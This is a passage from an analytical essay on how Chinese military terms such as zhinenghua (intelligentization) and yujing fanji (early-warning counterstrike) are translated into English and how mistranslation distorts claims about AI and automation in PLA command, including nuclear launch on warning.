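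The newer name fits the policy of *xinxihua*, from *xinxi*, "information". Translators write "informatization" or "informationization". Kania describes the policy as a programme to use information technology to support every aspect of military power, begun under Jiang Zemin and continued under Hu Jintao, who between them led China from 1989 to 2012. It covered satellites and data links as well as command posts. "Informatized" is awkward English but unlikely to mislead, since few readers would think it means that a computer makes decisions.

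### English versions of *zhinenghua*

*Zhineng* means intelligence in the sense of mental ability. The intelligence that spies collect is called *qingbao*. *Zhineng* appears in both *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence", and *zhineng shouji*, "smartphone", so a device described as *zhineng* may contain a neural network, or only a chip and some fixed rules.

| English version | What a reader may take it to mean | Problem |
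|---|---|---|
| "Intelligentized" | Some kind of technical term | Needs explaining, and the "-ed" suggests a finished change |
| "Intelligent" | Clever, or able to think | "Intelligent warfare" could simply mean good tactics |
| "Smart" | Equipped with sensors and software, like a smart bomb | Can understate the role of AI |
| "AI-enabled" | Running on artificial intelligence | Clear, but wrong if the author means ordinary programming |
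| "Military intelligence", for *junshi zhinenghua* | Spying | A mistranslation |

Kania uses "intelligentized", as do Wang and colleagues. In the CNA report *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) prefer "intelligent warfare" for the fighting and "military intelligentization" for the wider military use of AI. The official English version of China's 2015 defence white paper used "smart". "AI-enabled" is the best choice for a particular system if the source describes what the AI does.

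The last row of the table shows a real mistake that is easy to make. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's notes cite a series of articles on big data in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. The series title refers to "military intelligentization" in one note and "military intelligence" in another, although the Chinese is the same. A reader who saw only the second note would think the articles were about espionage.

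Translators have no agreed definition of intelligentization to work from. Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had yet to adopt one, "let alone a formal plan". A month later, Pollpeter and Kerrigan also reported no consensus. One of the few Chinese definitions they found describes the wide use of AI in "military construction" to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". "Construction" is presumably *jianshe*, which here means building up forces and institutions rather than putting up buildings. "Replace" is harder to attribute to translation, since it fits the contrast Pollpeter and Kerrigan draw between the two policies. Informatized warfare uses information systems to assist people, while intelligent warfare gives AI some of the functions that people used to perform.

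Official usage is looser. Wang and colleagues report that before a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, state media advertised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. *People's Daily* gave three examples: unmanned combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring equipment. The last two have little to do with who makes decisions in a war.

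### Tracing a claim about replacing people

Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that a minority of Chinese writers expect machines to "completely replace humans" over time, because future war will be so fast and complex. They based the report on 52 articles from six Chinese outlets, with about two-thirds of the articles from *PLA Daily*. The articles appeared between October 2017, when Xi called for faster military intelligentization, and December 2020. Pollpeter and Kerrigan sorted them by theme and caution that the articles are press opinion, which may not match official policy or the technology the PLA is developing.

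One source for the sentence is He Lei's *Intelligent Warfare Is Not Far Away*, which *PLA Daily* published in August 2019. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite He for the view that autonomous systems will replace people in every area where they can be replaced. This claim is weaker than "completely", and nearly circular, because it doesn't specify which areas those are. On the next page, they cite the same article for his expectation that people will work out of sight, "mainly serving as commanders and staff officers". As Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe the article, then, He expects people to leave the battlefield but remain in command. Citing it as evidence that China plans to take people out of decisions would reverse its meaning.

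Most of the other authors are more explicit about commanders. Cooperation between people and machines, one of the most common themes, appeared in 34 of the 52 articles, and most authors who discussed it wanted people to remain dominant. Some cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war, and others argued that a machine cannot match a commander's cunning. Li Xu wrote in 2019 that commanders at all levels must "personally make decisions" and issue combat orders, and that total autonomy for machines would be a disaster for humanity.

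The English title of Li's article, *Intelligent Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away*, sounds as if people were trying to escape. The Chinese verb *rang* can mean "let" or "make", and "will not make people step aside" fits his argument much better.

The emphasis on people may be partly ritual. An officer writing in the party's press has good reason to repeat that people decide wars, whatever he expects from the technology. *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) is an article for Chinese sailors that the US Naval War College translated. Within two paragraphs, Zhang writes that new kinds of weapon systems will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", and then that officers, soldiers and ordinary people still determine how a war ends. Either sentence could be quoted to support a confident claim, but the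 second is a general statement about war that would still be true in Zhang's terms if software chose every target.

### Chinese authors who expect machines to decide

Some Chinese authors do expect machines to take over decisions. Writing in *PLA Daily* in January 2019, Li Minghai took the victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol as a sign of what neural networks would do in command. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that he concluded AI will take people "out of the loop". He thinks machines now support human decisions, but that people will at some point support decisions made by machines. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen give "higher-level AI" sole responsibility for coordinating operations, controlling the pace of battle and making decisions.

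Speed is the main reason. Military writers often divide a decision into four stages (observe, orient, decide, act), known as the OODA loop, and assume the side that completes them faster will win. Several writers in the CNA study expect AI to shorten decisions from seconds to milliseconds or less. Nobody can approve anything in a millisecond, so an army that wanted this speed would have to let software act within limits people had set beforehand.

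Even Li Minghai's position is unclear, because Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite his article among those arguing that machines cannot replace human creativity and flexibility. He may have meant that people will keep the creative part of command but lose the routine decisions, or that they will keep the creative part only for now. His phrase "out of the loop" is also borrowed from American usage and does not specify which step people no longer take part in.

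More recent writing describes the steps in greater detail. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The journal articles came from 16 Chinese journals, some run by PLA institutions and others that often publish PLA researchers. The largest theme was the use of AI in "kill chains", the sequence of finding, tracking and striking a target. Wang and colleagues print part of a January 2025 *PLA Daily* article in Chinese and English, so readers can check the wording.

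Gao and Chen, who serve in an air-defence brigade, propose that commanders stop assigning a particular weapon in advance. A list of targets would go out in real time, and software would compare the available weapons, assign one to each target and end by "autonomously closing the kill chain". The English is accurate, since the Chinese uses *zizhu*, the usual word for "autonomous", which an author who meant only computer assistance could have left out. Yet the software is called a *fuzhu juece xitong*, a "system for assisting decisions". As with the Russian jamming system Bylina, the name suggests that the system gives advice, but the description has it making a choice itself.

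The machine's choice is narrower than "autonomously" suggests, because it matches weapons to targets that are already on the list. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject for the verb "issue", so either an officer or a program could be issuing the list, and the passage does not mention a commander's approval. In the method's name, *dingdan paidan*, *dingdan* is an order in the commercial sense, and *paidan* is what a ride-hailing app does when it assigns a person's ride request to a driver. Wang and colleagues translate the name as "order-dispatch model", which sounds like sending military orders.

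For now this is largely a plan. Wang and colleagues found plenty of reports of AI in warehouses and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up the OODA loop, with no concrete applications or published results. They also found that some PLA authors fear algorithms will trap commanders in "information cocoons", where they see only the explanations the system offers. One instructor points out that an AI model cannot take responsibility for an action.

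Wang and colleagues compiled their list of journals by following one source to the next, could read only the abstracts of some articles, and had no good way to tell which papers were influential. They also warn that academic work may not represent what PLA units do. Their study offers strong evidence of what interests Chinese officers and engineers, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA has put into service.

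*Zhinenghua* can include removing people from some decisions, and a few authors want this done extensively. The word alone does not show which decisions an author means, and most of the detailed proposals concern drones, air defence and conventional strikes.

### Automation in Chinese nuclear command

Neither the CNA nor the RAND study is about nuclear weapons, so a claim that intelligentization will reach nuclear decisions needs separate evidence. Wang and colleagues note that PLA authors gave little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. They suggest that these writers may lack interest in such subjects, discuss them only in restricted journals, or leave them to civilian specialists.

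Cunningham uses "automated" for the network that carries orders from the top leaders on the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee. The orders probably pass through the Rocket Force headquarters and a missile base to the launch units. The network can skip levels of command, which matters most if an attack has destroyed the missile base.

The rest of her account makes an automatic launcher look unlikely, at least when she wrote it in 2019. China kept its warheads in a central depot, apart from the missiles, until the leaders ordered a higher state of alert, so no computer could have fired a nuclear missile in peacetime. She found no evidence that the leaders had delegated authority to launch in case an attack killed them, the problem Perimeter was meant to solve. When Chinese leaders had to choose between strict control and a force more likely to survive, they chose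 control. But China has since improved its early warning and moved towards *yujing fanji*, or early-warning counterstrike, which would leave less time for people to act.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, report that an expert writing in *PLA Daily* in July 2021 cautioned against developing automated nuclear retaliation systems, citing two false alarms, in 1980 and 1983. The first is presumably the American alarms that a faulty computer chip set off, and the second the Soviet satellite alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged to be false.

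"Automated" in Richter and Tom's summary could translate *zidong* or *zidonghua*, but the context makes clear that it describes a system that might fire because of a machine's mistake, since a false alarm is hardly a reason to fear a network that carries a leader's order. The article is one expert's opinion and does not commit the government, but it appeared in the armed forces' newspaper, where an argument against official policy would be surprising. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation.

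The evidence from technical research is less reassuring. *Fear of False Negatives*, by Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2018. Richter and Tom describe it as an analysis of 904 technical writings on AI in Chinese. Its main finding was that the chief concern in these writings was false negatives, in which a warning system misses a real attack. American military analysts worried more about false positives, in which the system reports an attack that is not happening.

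The difference matters because reducing one error tends to increase the other. A warning program raises an alarm when a signal looks enough like a missile. If engineers lower the threshold for an alarm, the program will miss fewer missiles but react to more reflections and faulty readings. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with any given set of sensors, somebody has to choose which error to reduce. A country that fears losing its small nuclear force in a surprise attack has an understandable reason to prefer the more sensitive setting.

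The finding is less decisive than the number 904 suggests. Papers on AI cover many uses besides nuclear warning, and an engineer working on detection will naturally write about targets the system missed. The sample can show what technical authors were trying to improve in the years before 2018, but not what Chinese leaders would accept as grounds for a launch.

In an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman called the extent to which China would integrate AI into nuclear command "opaque at best". She saw no sign that China would put AI directly into a nuclear weapon, and thought early warning, decision support and targeting were more likely uses. She said Chinese planners also recognised the danger of a false positive, especially if an enemy fed false information into their systems.

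Saalman found relatively little discussion of keeping a human in the loop in the technical and strategic journals she surveyed. This is weak evidence in the technical journals, because an article on image recognition would not normally discuss authority to launch, but stronger evidence in the strategic ones. She added that a Chinese speaker at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, had called a human in the loop necessary. Saalman doubted, however, that people in any country would have time to intervene once machine learning had sped up both strike and counterstrike.

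Official priorities still seem to favour speed. According to Richter and Tom, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats rapid response as essential and has very little on false alarms. They also cite praise in 2025 for the director of a Rocket Force research office who had eliminated "security measures" that slowed down command and control. In English, the phrase could refer to encryption, checks on whether an order is genuine, or approvals by officers. Removing the approvals would take people out of the process, while removing encryption delays would make the network faster without changing anyone's role.

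## "Early-warning counterstrike" in Chinese and American texts

English texts usually translate *yujing fanji* as "early-warning counterstrike" and note that it is China's version of launch on warning. *Yu* means "beforehand" and *jing* means "alarm", and together they make the everyday word for an official warning, such as one about a typhoon. *Fan* means "back" or "against" and *ji* means "strike", so *fanji* is a counterattack, in war or in football. The full term describes a counterattack that follows a warning, but it does not specify whether the missiles leave before the enemy's warheads land, who gives the order or which steps are automatic.

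In "early-warning counterstrike", the warning describes the strike, while the Chinese *yujing fanji* puts the two words side by side and so links them more loosely. The notes to Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, cite papers by engineers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering with "early warning and counterattack" in their English titles. On the wording alone, *yujing fanji* would also cover a country that received a warning, moved its mobile launchers out of danger, waited for the explosions and then fired back.

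Chinese has a closer match for "launch on warning" in *yujing fashe*, literally "warning launch". "Launch under attack" is harder to translate briefly. A literal version would be something like *zaoshou gongji shi fashe*, "launch when suffering an attack". PLA writers may prefer *fanji* because it fits China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. *Fanji* implies that somebody else started the war, while *fashe* only describes missiles leaving their launchers. *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Zhao 2015) points out that China's 2015 defence white paper gives its nuclear weapons two purposes, "strategic deterrence and nuclear counterattack".

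Another possible reason for the name is that the Rocket Force engineers were evaluating a whole operation, including the warning equipment, and "launch" would cover only the last part of it. Cheng quotes some of them calling early-warning counterstrike a "new form" of active defence, but none of the passages she quotes explains the choice of name.

### The 2013 textbook passage

The best Chinese evidence about timing is a sentence in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which 35 scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote for Chinese officers. In *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, Kulacki (2015) translated the sentence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear risks. Cheng quotes a different translation by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute.

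| Part of the sentence | Kulacki's translation | The institute's translation, quoted by Cheng |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | "When conditions are prepared and when necessary" | "When the conditions are present and it is necessary" |
| Evidence of an attack | "under conditions confirming the enemy has launched nuclear missiles" | "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles" |
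| Moment of launch | "before the enemy nuclear warheads have reached their targets" | "before the enemy nuclear payloads have reached their targets" |
| Response | "quickly launch a nuclear missile retaliatory strike" | "[we] can rapidly launch a nuclear missile counterattack" |

Both versions put the launch before the first explosion, so the sentence describes launch on warning as defined here. Cheng reasonably introduces it as an explicit description of early-warning counterstrike, although the passage as she quotes it does not contain that term.

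The square brackets in the last row mark a word the translator added, because the Chinese apparently leaves out who would launch. "Confirming" has no subject in the English either. Kulacki notes that the textbook does not explain how the PLA would confirm an attack or discuss the risk of launching on a false alarm. The translated sentence therefore does not show whether a leader, an officer or a program would confirm the attack.

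The English wording of the precondition also varies. Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) describes the conditions as "ripe". "Prepared" and "ripe" suggest that China still had work to do, perhaps on its satellites and radars, while "present" could refer to the circumstances on the day of an attack.

The word "can" caused more trouble. In 2015 Kulacki wrote that the PLA "plans" to launch on warning, if necessary, to deal with the danger of losing its missiles in a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' web page *China’s Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015) went further in its title, though its summary claims only that Chinese military sources "suggest pressure is building".

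Two years later Kulacki talked to some of the textbook's authors. They told him that "can" meant China could launch on warning without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, not that it had the equipment to do so or intended to (Kulacki 2017, *Chinese Military Strategy*). They had not thought about foreign readers, and their Chinese readers would have known that the academy neither assesses equipment nor announces policy.

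Kulacki concluded that his original report was accurate, but "plans" is stronger than anything the authors described. In the textbook's next sentence, they write that such a launch is consistent with no first use, which supports their account. But they also argue that launching early would save China's nuclear forces from great losses, which reads more like a recommendation. They were also explaining themselves to an American four years after publication and had some reason to make the passage sound mild. At the least, they thought launching on warning was permissible and saw a military advantage in it.

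### "Strategic early warning" and "rapid response"

The 2015 white paper was the first to promise to "improve strategic early warning" for China's nuclear forces. Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, saw several possible meanings. China might want satellites and radars so that it could launch on warning or guide missile defences. "Strategic warning" can also mean noticing that an enemy is mobilising for war, which requires no missile-detection system.

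The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* makes the mobilisation reading less likely. According to Richter and Tom, it uses "strategic early warning" for the detection of ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. They found that PLA writers connect the detection of cruise missiles and stealth aircraft with air and missile defence, not with a nuclear launch. So when a white paper mentions early warning, the term may refer partly to air and missile defence. The November 2025 white paper mentioned early warning again, according to the Miami Herald.

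"Rapid response" is just as imprecise. The white papers have used it since 2004, when foreign analysts thought China would wait days or even a week before retaliating. Retaliating within an hour would be much faster but would still not be launch on warning. In the translation that Cheng quotes, the 2020 textbook calls for missiles to be ready to launch "in a relatively short period of time after receiving an order". That time is measured from the order, not from the enemy's launch, so the speed required is in transmitting the order and launching the missiles after somebody has decided to use them.

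Cheng notes that the 2020 textbook omits early-warning counterstrike. She infers that China wants more readiness without committing itself to a launch before impact. But she attributes both textbooks to the Academy of Military Science, while Richter and Tom cite the 2020 one as published by the National Defense University's press. If they are right, the omission reflects a difference between two institutions' textbooks rather than a change of mind within one institution.

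Chinese officials have also criticised launch on warning by name. Kulacki (2019), in *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack*, reports that in October 2019 Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called on all nuclear-armed states to abandon it. Asked about the academy's suggestion, Fu replied that in his view such a posture would be incompatible with no first use. "China rejects" is a strong title for one official's speech and personal view, but Fu was speaking for the ministry at a major conference, and Kulacki calls the speech an unprecedented official statement.

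The academy and Fu disagreed about what counts as using a nuclear weapon. China can reply before impact and keep its promise if an enemy "uses" its weapons when it fires them, but not if use means an explosion. A separate name might help the PLA develop *yujing fanji* while diplomats condemn launch on warning, though no source shows that anyone chose the name for this purpose.

### The Pentagon's changing comparison

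The US Department of Defense reports to Congress every year on China's armed forces. *China’s worrisome edge toward a ‘launch-on-warning’ nuclear posture*, an opinion article in The Hill about what was apparently the 2020 edition, already used the American term in its headline. Cheng reads the 2024 edition as equating early-warning counterstrike with launch on warning. In December 2025, the department's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) called it "similar to launch on warning". An editor may have changed the phrase without meaning much by it, but "similar" is the better word because the Chinese name leaves the timing open.

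American texts use "launch under attack" loosely, which complicates the comparison. Cheng notes that it is the official name of the American posture but writes "launch on warning" for simplicity. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* uses "launch-under-attack" for a posture China might adopt. Taken literally, the term means the reverse of what the 2013 textbook describes.

The 2025 edition has unusually precise figures, and most of them come with a hedge.

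| Finding in the 2025 edition | Hedge | Step in the command chain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch | "reportedly" | Detecting |
| An alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes | "reportedly" | Detecting |
| Ground radars can corroborate the satellite alert and add data | "probably" | Assessing |
| The information enables "a command authority" to launch before impact | "probably" | Deciding |
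| Crews launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024 | None | Launching |
| More than 100 silos hold missiles of the DF-31 class | "likely" | Launching |

None of the figures measures how long anyone would have to decide. Zhao puts the flight time from the United States at 20 to 30 minutes, so an alert at minute three or four would leave between 16 and 27 minutes for everything else. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave less time. Zhao estimated that Chinese leaders would have at most 15 minutes to decide. Hans Kristensen, an American analyst of nuclear forces whom Cheng quotes, expects only "a couple of minutes of deliberation". Both estimates, though far apart, describe people deliberating.

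The rapid launches in December 2024 are good evidence that crews can fire several missiles quickly, but they do not show what would prompt the order. An earlier practice launch raised a similar question. The Pentagon had described it under the heading of launch on warning, so *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (2024), a blog post by Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, inferred that American intelligence saw it as a launch-on-warning drill. The blogger added that there was no way to know what the launch had tested.

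American texts use different verbs to link warning to a counterstrike. The Pentagon wrote in 2025 that warning "enables" one, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a 2024 definition that Cheng quotes, wrote that it "allows" one. The Miami Herald, summarising the Pentagon's 2024 edition, wrote that warning "would trigger a counterstrike". "Enables" and "allows" leave a leader free not to launch, but "trigger" suggests that the warning itself sets off the missiles.

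Hedges in the 2025 edition disappeared when others summarised it. *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025) kept "reportedly" when quoting the sentence about 90 seconds. Two days later, a bullet-point summary by Erickson (2025) listed "90-second ICBM detection" and more than 100 loaded silos as features of China's posture, without "reportedly" or "likely", although the Pentagon had described "attempts to achieve" a capability.

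Specialists disagree about how far China has moved from having that capability to adopting a launch-on-warning posture. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had warning systems, missiles ready for launch at short notice and a command structure fast enough for a rudimentary version. They added that the PLA "does not appear" to have adopted the posture yet. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting it now, and cites the Defense Intelligence Agency's view that China is bringing some new silos into such a posture.

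News reports simplified the wording further. The Washington Times (2025) turned "similar to launch on warning" into "launch-on-warning nuclear strike capabilities". The Ukrainian agency UNN, retelling a New York Times article about the Pentagon's findings, used the headline *Beijing prepares for a possible nuclear "preemptive strike"*, although its own text describes a counterattack before enemy missiles explode. A pre-emptive strike comes before the enemy fires, so the headline wrongly implies that China is planning to start a nuclear war.

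The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. It came out later in the year than any earlier edition, so it is not yet unusual that a newer one hasn't appeared.

### Xi's "high level of alert"

In December 2012, less than three weeks after becoming party leader, Xi Jinping spoke to China's missile force, then called the Second Artillery. The Union of Concerned Scientists learned of the speech from a commentary by the force's commander, Wei Fenghe, and its party secretary, Zhang Haiyang. Kulacki and Rust (2024), in *Xi Jinping’s Thoughts on China’s Nuclear Weapons*, recall that a Chinese colleague noticed that the commentary used new language about the alert level of missiles and thought the two generals might be trying to influence Xi. The Union mentioned this language in a report that concluded China might move some of its nuclear forces to launch on warning.

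Kulacki and Rust later obtained the whole speech, which the PLA had printed for officers at regimental level and above. It contains the phrase, so the generals may simply have been repeating their new leader. Xi told the force to establish an "operational duty system" that maintains "a high level of alert" in peacetime and war. He was talking about readiness to fight, and the force he was addressing has conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. The speech also covered party loyalty and corruption, but it did not discuss nuclear strategy or announce that nuclear missiles would go on alert.

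"Alert" is the difficult word. In American writing about nuclear weapons, a missile "on alert" is one its crew can fire within minutes. The Chinese word was probably *jiebei*, which means being on guard and can apply to police before a public holiday. Translating it as "a high level of readiness" would have suggested the American meaning less strongly, though it might also have hidden a hint about nuclear forces if Xi intended one.

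The full text does not rule that out. Kulacki and Rust accept that the several hundred silos China built afterwards are consistent with Xi's instructions. Almost any improvement to the missile force would be consistent with them. The silos are evidence by themselves, and the speech adds little to that evidence. The speech also provides no evidence about automation, because a duty system consists of people taking turns to be ready.

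### Yang Chengjun and "within minutes"

In May 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired missile-force officer, published an article in the Chinese magazine *Zuguo* ("Motherland") titled, in English, "It is inappropriate to hype up nuclear-related issues on the Internet". That August the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported on it under the headline *China can launch nuclear counterattacks within minutes* (2020).

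Two English summaries differ in using "within minutes" to describe the detection of an attack. CCAS's *Retired Chinese PLARF Officer Claims China Has Early Warning System* says Yang wrote that China could detect a nuclear missile attack "within minutes" of its launch and counterattack before the missiles landed. Chinascope has almost the same sentence, but the two are not independent, since both seem to follow Kyodo's reporting. On this wording, the counterattack could come 20 minutes after the detection, as long as it came before impact.

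The headline is not strictly false, since twenty minutes can be described as "minutes", but most readers will imagine two or three and wonder how any leader could decide so fast. The opening of Kyodo's story is already unclear, describing a counterattack "within minutes before they land". CCAS is also unclear further down, where it discusses what would follow "if a counterattack can be carried out within a few minutes". Yang's Chinese sentence would show which verb the phrase modifies.

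Yang's claim deserves some skepticism even when translated correctly. He had left the force, and he also wrote that China's overall nuclear capability was not inferior to that of Russia or the United States, which few specialists would have accepted in 2020. Kulacki had written months earlier that no other country could yet detect missile launches as Russia and the United States could. Yang does not claim in either summary that a machine would order the counterattack.

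### Fast warning without automatic retaliation

Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, treat speed and automatic retaliation as separate questions. They think China probably has no firm requirement for "dual phenomenology", the American rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, but is unlikely to maintain a system that retaliates automatically.

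The Pentagon's remark about radars corroborating satellites suggests that China has the hardware for such a rule. Richter and Tom are concerned that Chinese researchers want to fuse the data. A program would combine the satellite and radar readings into a single judgment of whether a missile is coming, instead of evaluating each separately.

Suppose a satellite reading and a radar reading are each ten times as likely if a missile is coming as if none is. A rule that required a ratio of fifty from each sensor would produce no alarm. A fusion program that treated the two readings as independent would multiply the ratios, get one hundred and perhaps report an attack with high confidence. If a single software fault had affected both readings, that confidence would be badly misplaced, and an officer who saw only the combined result could not tell.

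Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. A commander can still ask for two separate confirmations, as Richter and Tom acknowledge. Their evidence is mostly published research, including a study by researchers connected with the PLA's missile test complex at Korla that aimed to make detection faster and more automated. Other PLA-affiliated researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, and they concede that outsiders cannot assess China's rules with high confidence. They would change their view if, for example, they learned that operators treat fused results only as advice and also check each sensor.

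Artificial intelligence could be used at the same step. An earlier article from the Jamestown Foundation argues that China's early-warning capabilities give it more reason to use AI to process the data behind nuclear decisions. This would automate assessment, so Stefanovich's worry about officers relying solely on a machine's conclusions applies even if a person orders the launch.

The case against automatic retaliation is plausible but has less support than the case about sensors. Apart from the *PLA Daily* expert who warned against such systems in 2021, Richter and Tom rely on Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden on human control. Cheng argues that Xi would hesitate to give commanders advance authority to launch because he has concentrated power and seems to doubt the PLA's reliability. But a leader who distrusted his officers might find a machine more attractive, although he would still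 have to trust the officers who programmed and maintained it.

### When "counterstrike" sounds too late

A translation can also make the Chinese posture seem slower than it is. In ordinary English, a counterattack usually comes after the other side's attack has landed, so a reader told that China plans only for nuclear "counterattack" may assume that its leaders would wait for explosions. That was correct for most of China's nuclear history, and in 2019 Kulacki still described the policy as waiting to retaliate until after a first strike.

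*Fanji* can describe a launch either before or after a nuclear detonation. According to Cheng, Rocket Force engineers recommend early-warning counterstrike because China would no longer have to wait for a nuclear detonation before counterstriking. They evidently regard both the old practice and the new one as counterstrikes. Chinese officials could therefore keep promising "counterattack" and no first use in the same words while the planned launch moved from days after an explosion to minutes before one.

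That change would make the leaders much more dependent on sensors and software, and "counterstrike" hides this if nothing beside it gives the timing.

The misreading is most likely in short official statements. Few people would misread the 2013 textbook sentence or the Pentagon's definition, because both explicitly describe a launch before the enemy's warheads explode. "Early-warning counterstrike" is a good translation where the Chinese author gives only the name. Where the author describes a launch before impact, an English writer should include that detail, but should attribute the order to a machine only if the Chinese author does.

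## Machine translation, shared glossaries and ways to check a claim

People writing in English about nuclear command usually work from a phrase that several others have already handled. A translator has to choose one English word, even if the original allows two. A news agency shortens the official name and drops some qualifications. An analyst then fits the phrase into an argument, often in American doctrinal terms, and a headline writer may read only the opening lines.

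Even a claim that passes through few sources can reach the reader third-hand. Russian Defense Policy's *RVSN's Fourth Generation ASBU Being Introduced* (2011) is a blogger's translation of a report by the Russian agency RIA Novosti, which had spoken to Colonel Vadim Koval of the missile force.

Wording can also change within a single item. In March 2016 Interfax reported in a headline that the force was switching to an automated system that year, but wrote in the article that industrial firms were still testing the system and that the force would begin by installing "elements" of it. In its 2015 report, the agency used only "combat management system" in the headline but "automatic" further down.

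Later writers seldom check a translation against the original. Many cannot read the language, and agencies often cite a ministry statement without linking to it. An English phrase in quotation marks also looks like the speaker's own words, so there seems to be nothing to verify. Five articles that agree look like five separate sources, though all may rely on the same translation.

A claim made in English can be repeated in Russian and then quoted in English as if it were independent confirmation. The blog Russian Defense Policy summarises an article in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* by a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, who wrote that Perimeter "evaluated the situation and made decisions independently". His description appears to support the strongest American claims, but he also cites a New York Times article from October 1993, and that newspaper had published Blair's account the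 same year. An English writer who quotes Timoshenko to confirm Blair's account may therefore be partly repeating it. Timoshenko adds that Russia took the system off duty in 1995 under an arms control treaty, a claim the blogger follows with a question mark.

### A textbook translated by machine

Readers can check some claims about China against the Chinese text of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which is available. Richter and Tom attribute the 2020 edition to the National Defense University, and China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* confirms this.

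In 2022 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, published an English version of the 2020 book. An automated engine had translated it, and the institute warned readers to expect errors. People who see only a quoted sentence will not see that warning. The institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* also cautions that the book's series is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge.

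The think tank CSIS publishes a different English version of one chapter alongside the Chinese text, under the title *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (PLA National Defense University, 2020). The chapter is about deterrence, and the passage most relevant to command describes electronic and cyber attacks on an enemy. In the English version, "military and local ground" forces attack the enemy's "command, early warning, and air defense and anti-missile systems". The targets are translated accurately, but "local ground" is wrong because *jundi* means "military and civilian" here. The translator apparently took *di*, which can mean "ground", too literally. A reader might therefore picture army units instead of civilian specialists, but would not be misled about machines. Because the passage is about the enemy's systems, it provides no evidence of how China commands its own nuclear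 weapons.

A more serious error in the same chapter concerns who strikes first. The Chinese idiom *houfa zhiren* means gaining the upper hand by striking only after the enemy has struck. Its opposite, *xianfa zhiren*, differs by one character and means striking first. One sentence in the English text reverses the meaning by describing China's principle as "self-defense and pre-emptive measures". A few paragraphs earlier, the same text correctly translates the idiom as "only after being attacked". The institute's automated version has "post-attack", which is clumsy but keeps the correct order of events. An analyst who quoted only the smoother sentence could report that a Chinese military textbook endorses pre-emption.

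Some errors are already in the source text before translation. The first character of *mudi* ("purpose") differs by a single stroke from the character for "day". The scanned Chinese text has "day", so the English refers to "the day of defeat" where the author meant the aim of defeating an enemy without fighting. This mistake is fairly harmless because the sentence is so odd that a reader will suspect it. A reader has no such reason to suspect "pre-emptive measures", which is fluent English.

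Human translators are also tempted to use familiar American terms. Air University, the US Air Force school that hosts the institute, describes how hard it is to translate PLA terms so that they make sense "in a U.S. military context". That is a reasonable aim for American officers, but it encourages translators to render *yujing fanji* as "launch on warning", which specifies a timing that the Chinese term leaves open.

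Current language models are much better than the engines of 2022 and would probably avoid many of these errors. However, no test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover how they translate *avtomatizirovannyi* and *avtomaticheskii*, *kontrol'*, *zidonghua* or *yujing fanji* in military texts. General scores for Russian or Chinese translation would not show whether a model handles these terms correctly, because it could do very well overall and still confuse two adjectives whose difference rarely matters elsewhere. A useful test would include sentences that contain both Russian adjectives, and others in which only the context shows whether *zidonghua* refers to a staffed network. Until then, a user can ask the model to print the original term beside each translation, then look the term up.

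### What the glossaries settle

Over almost 20 years of meetings on arms control, Chinese and American scientists often found that the two sides interpreted the same term differently. To settle the meanings of nuclear terms in advance, they compiled a glossary of about 1,000 terms. The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in November 2008, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008).

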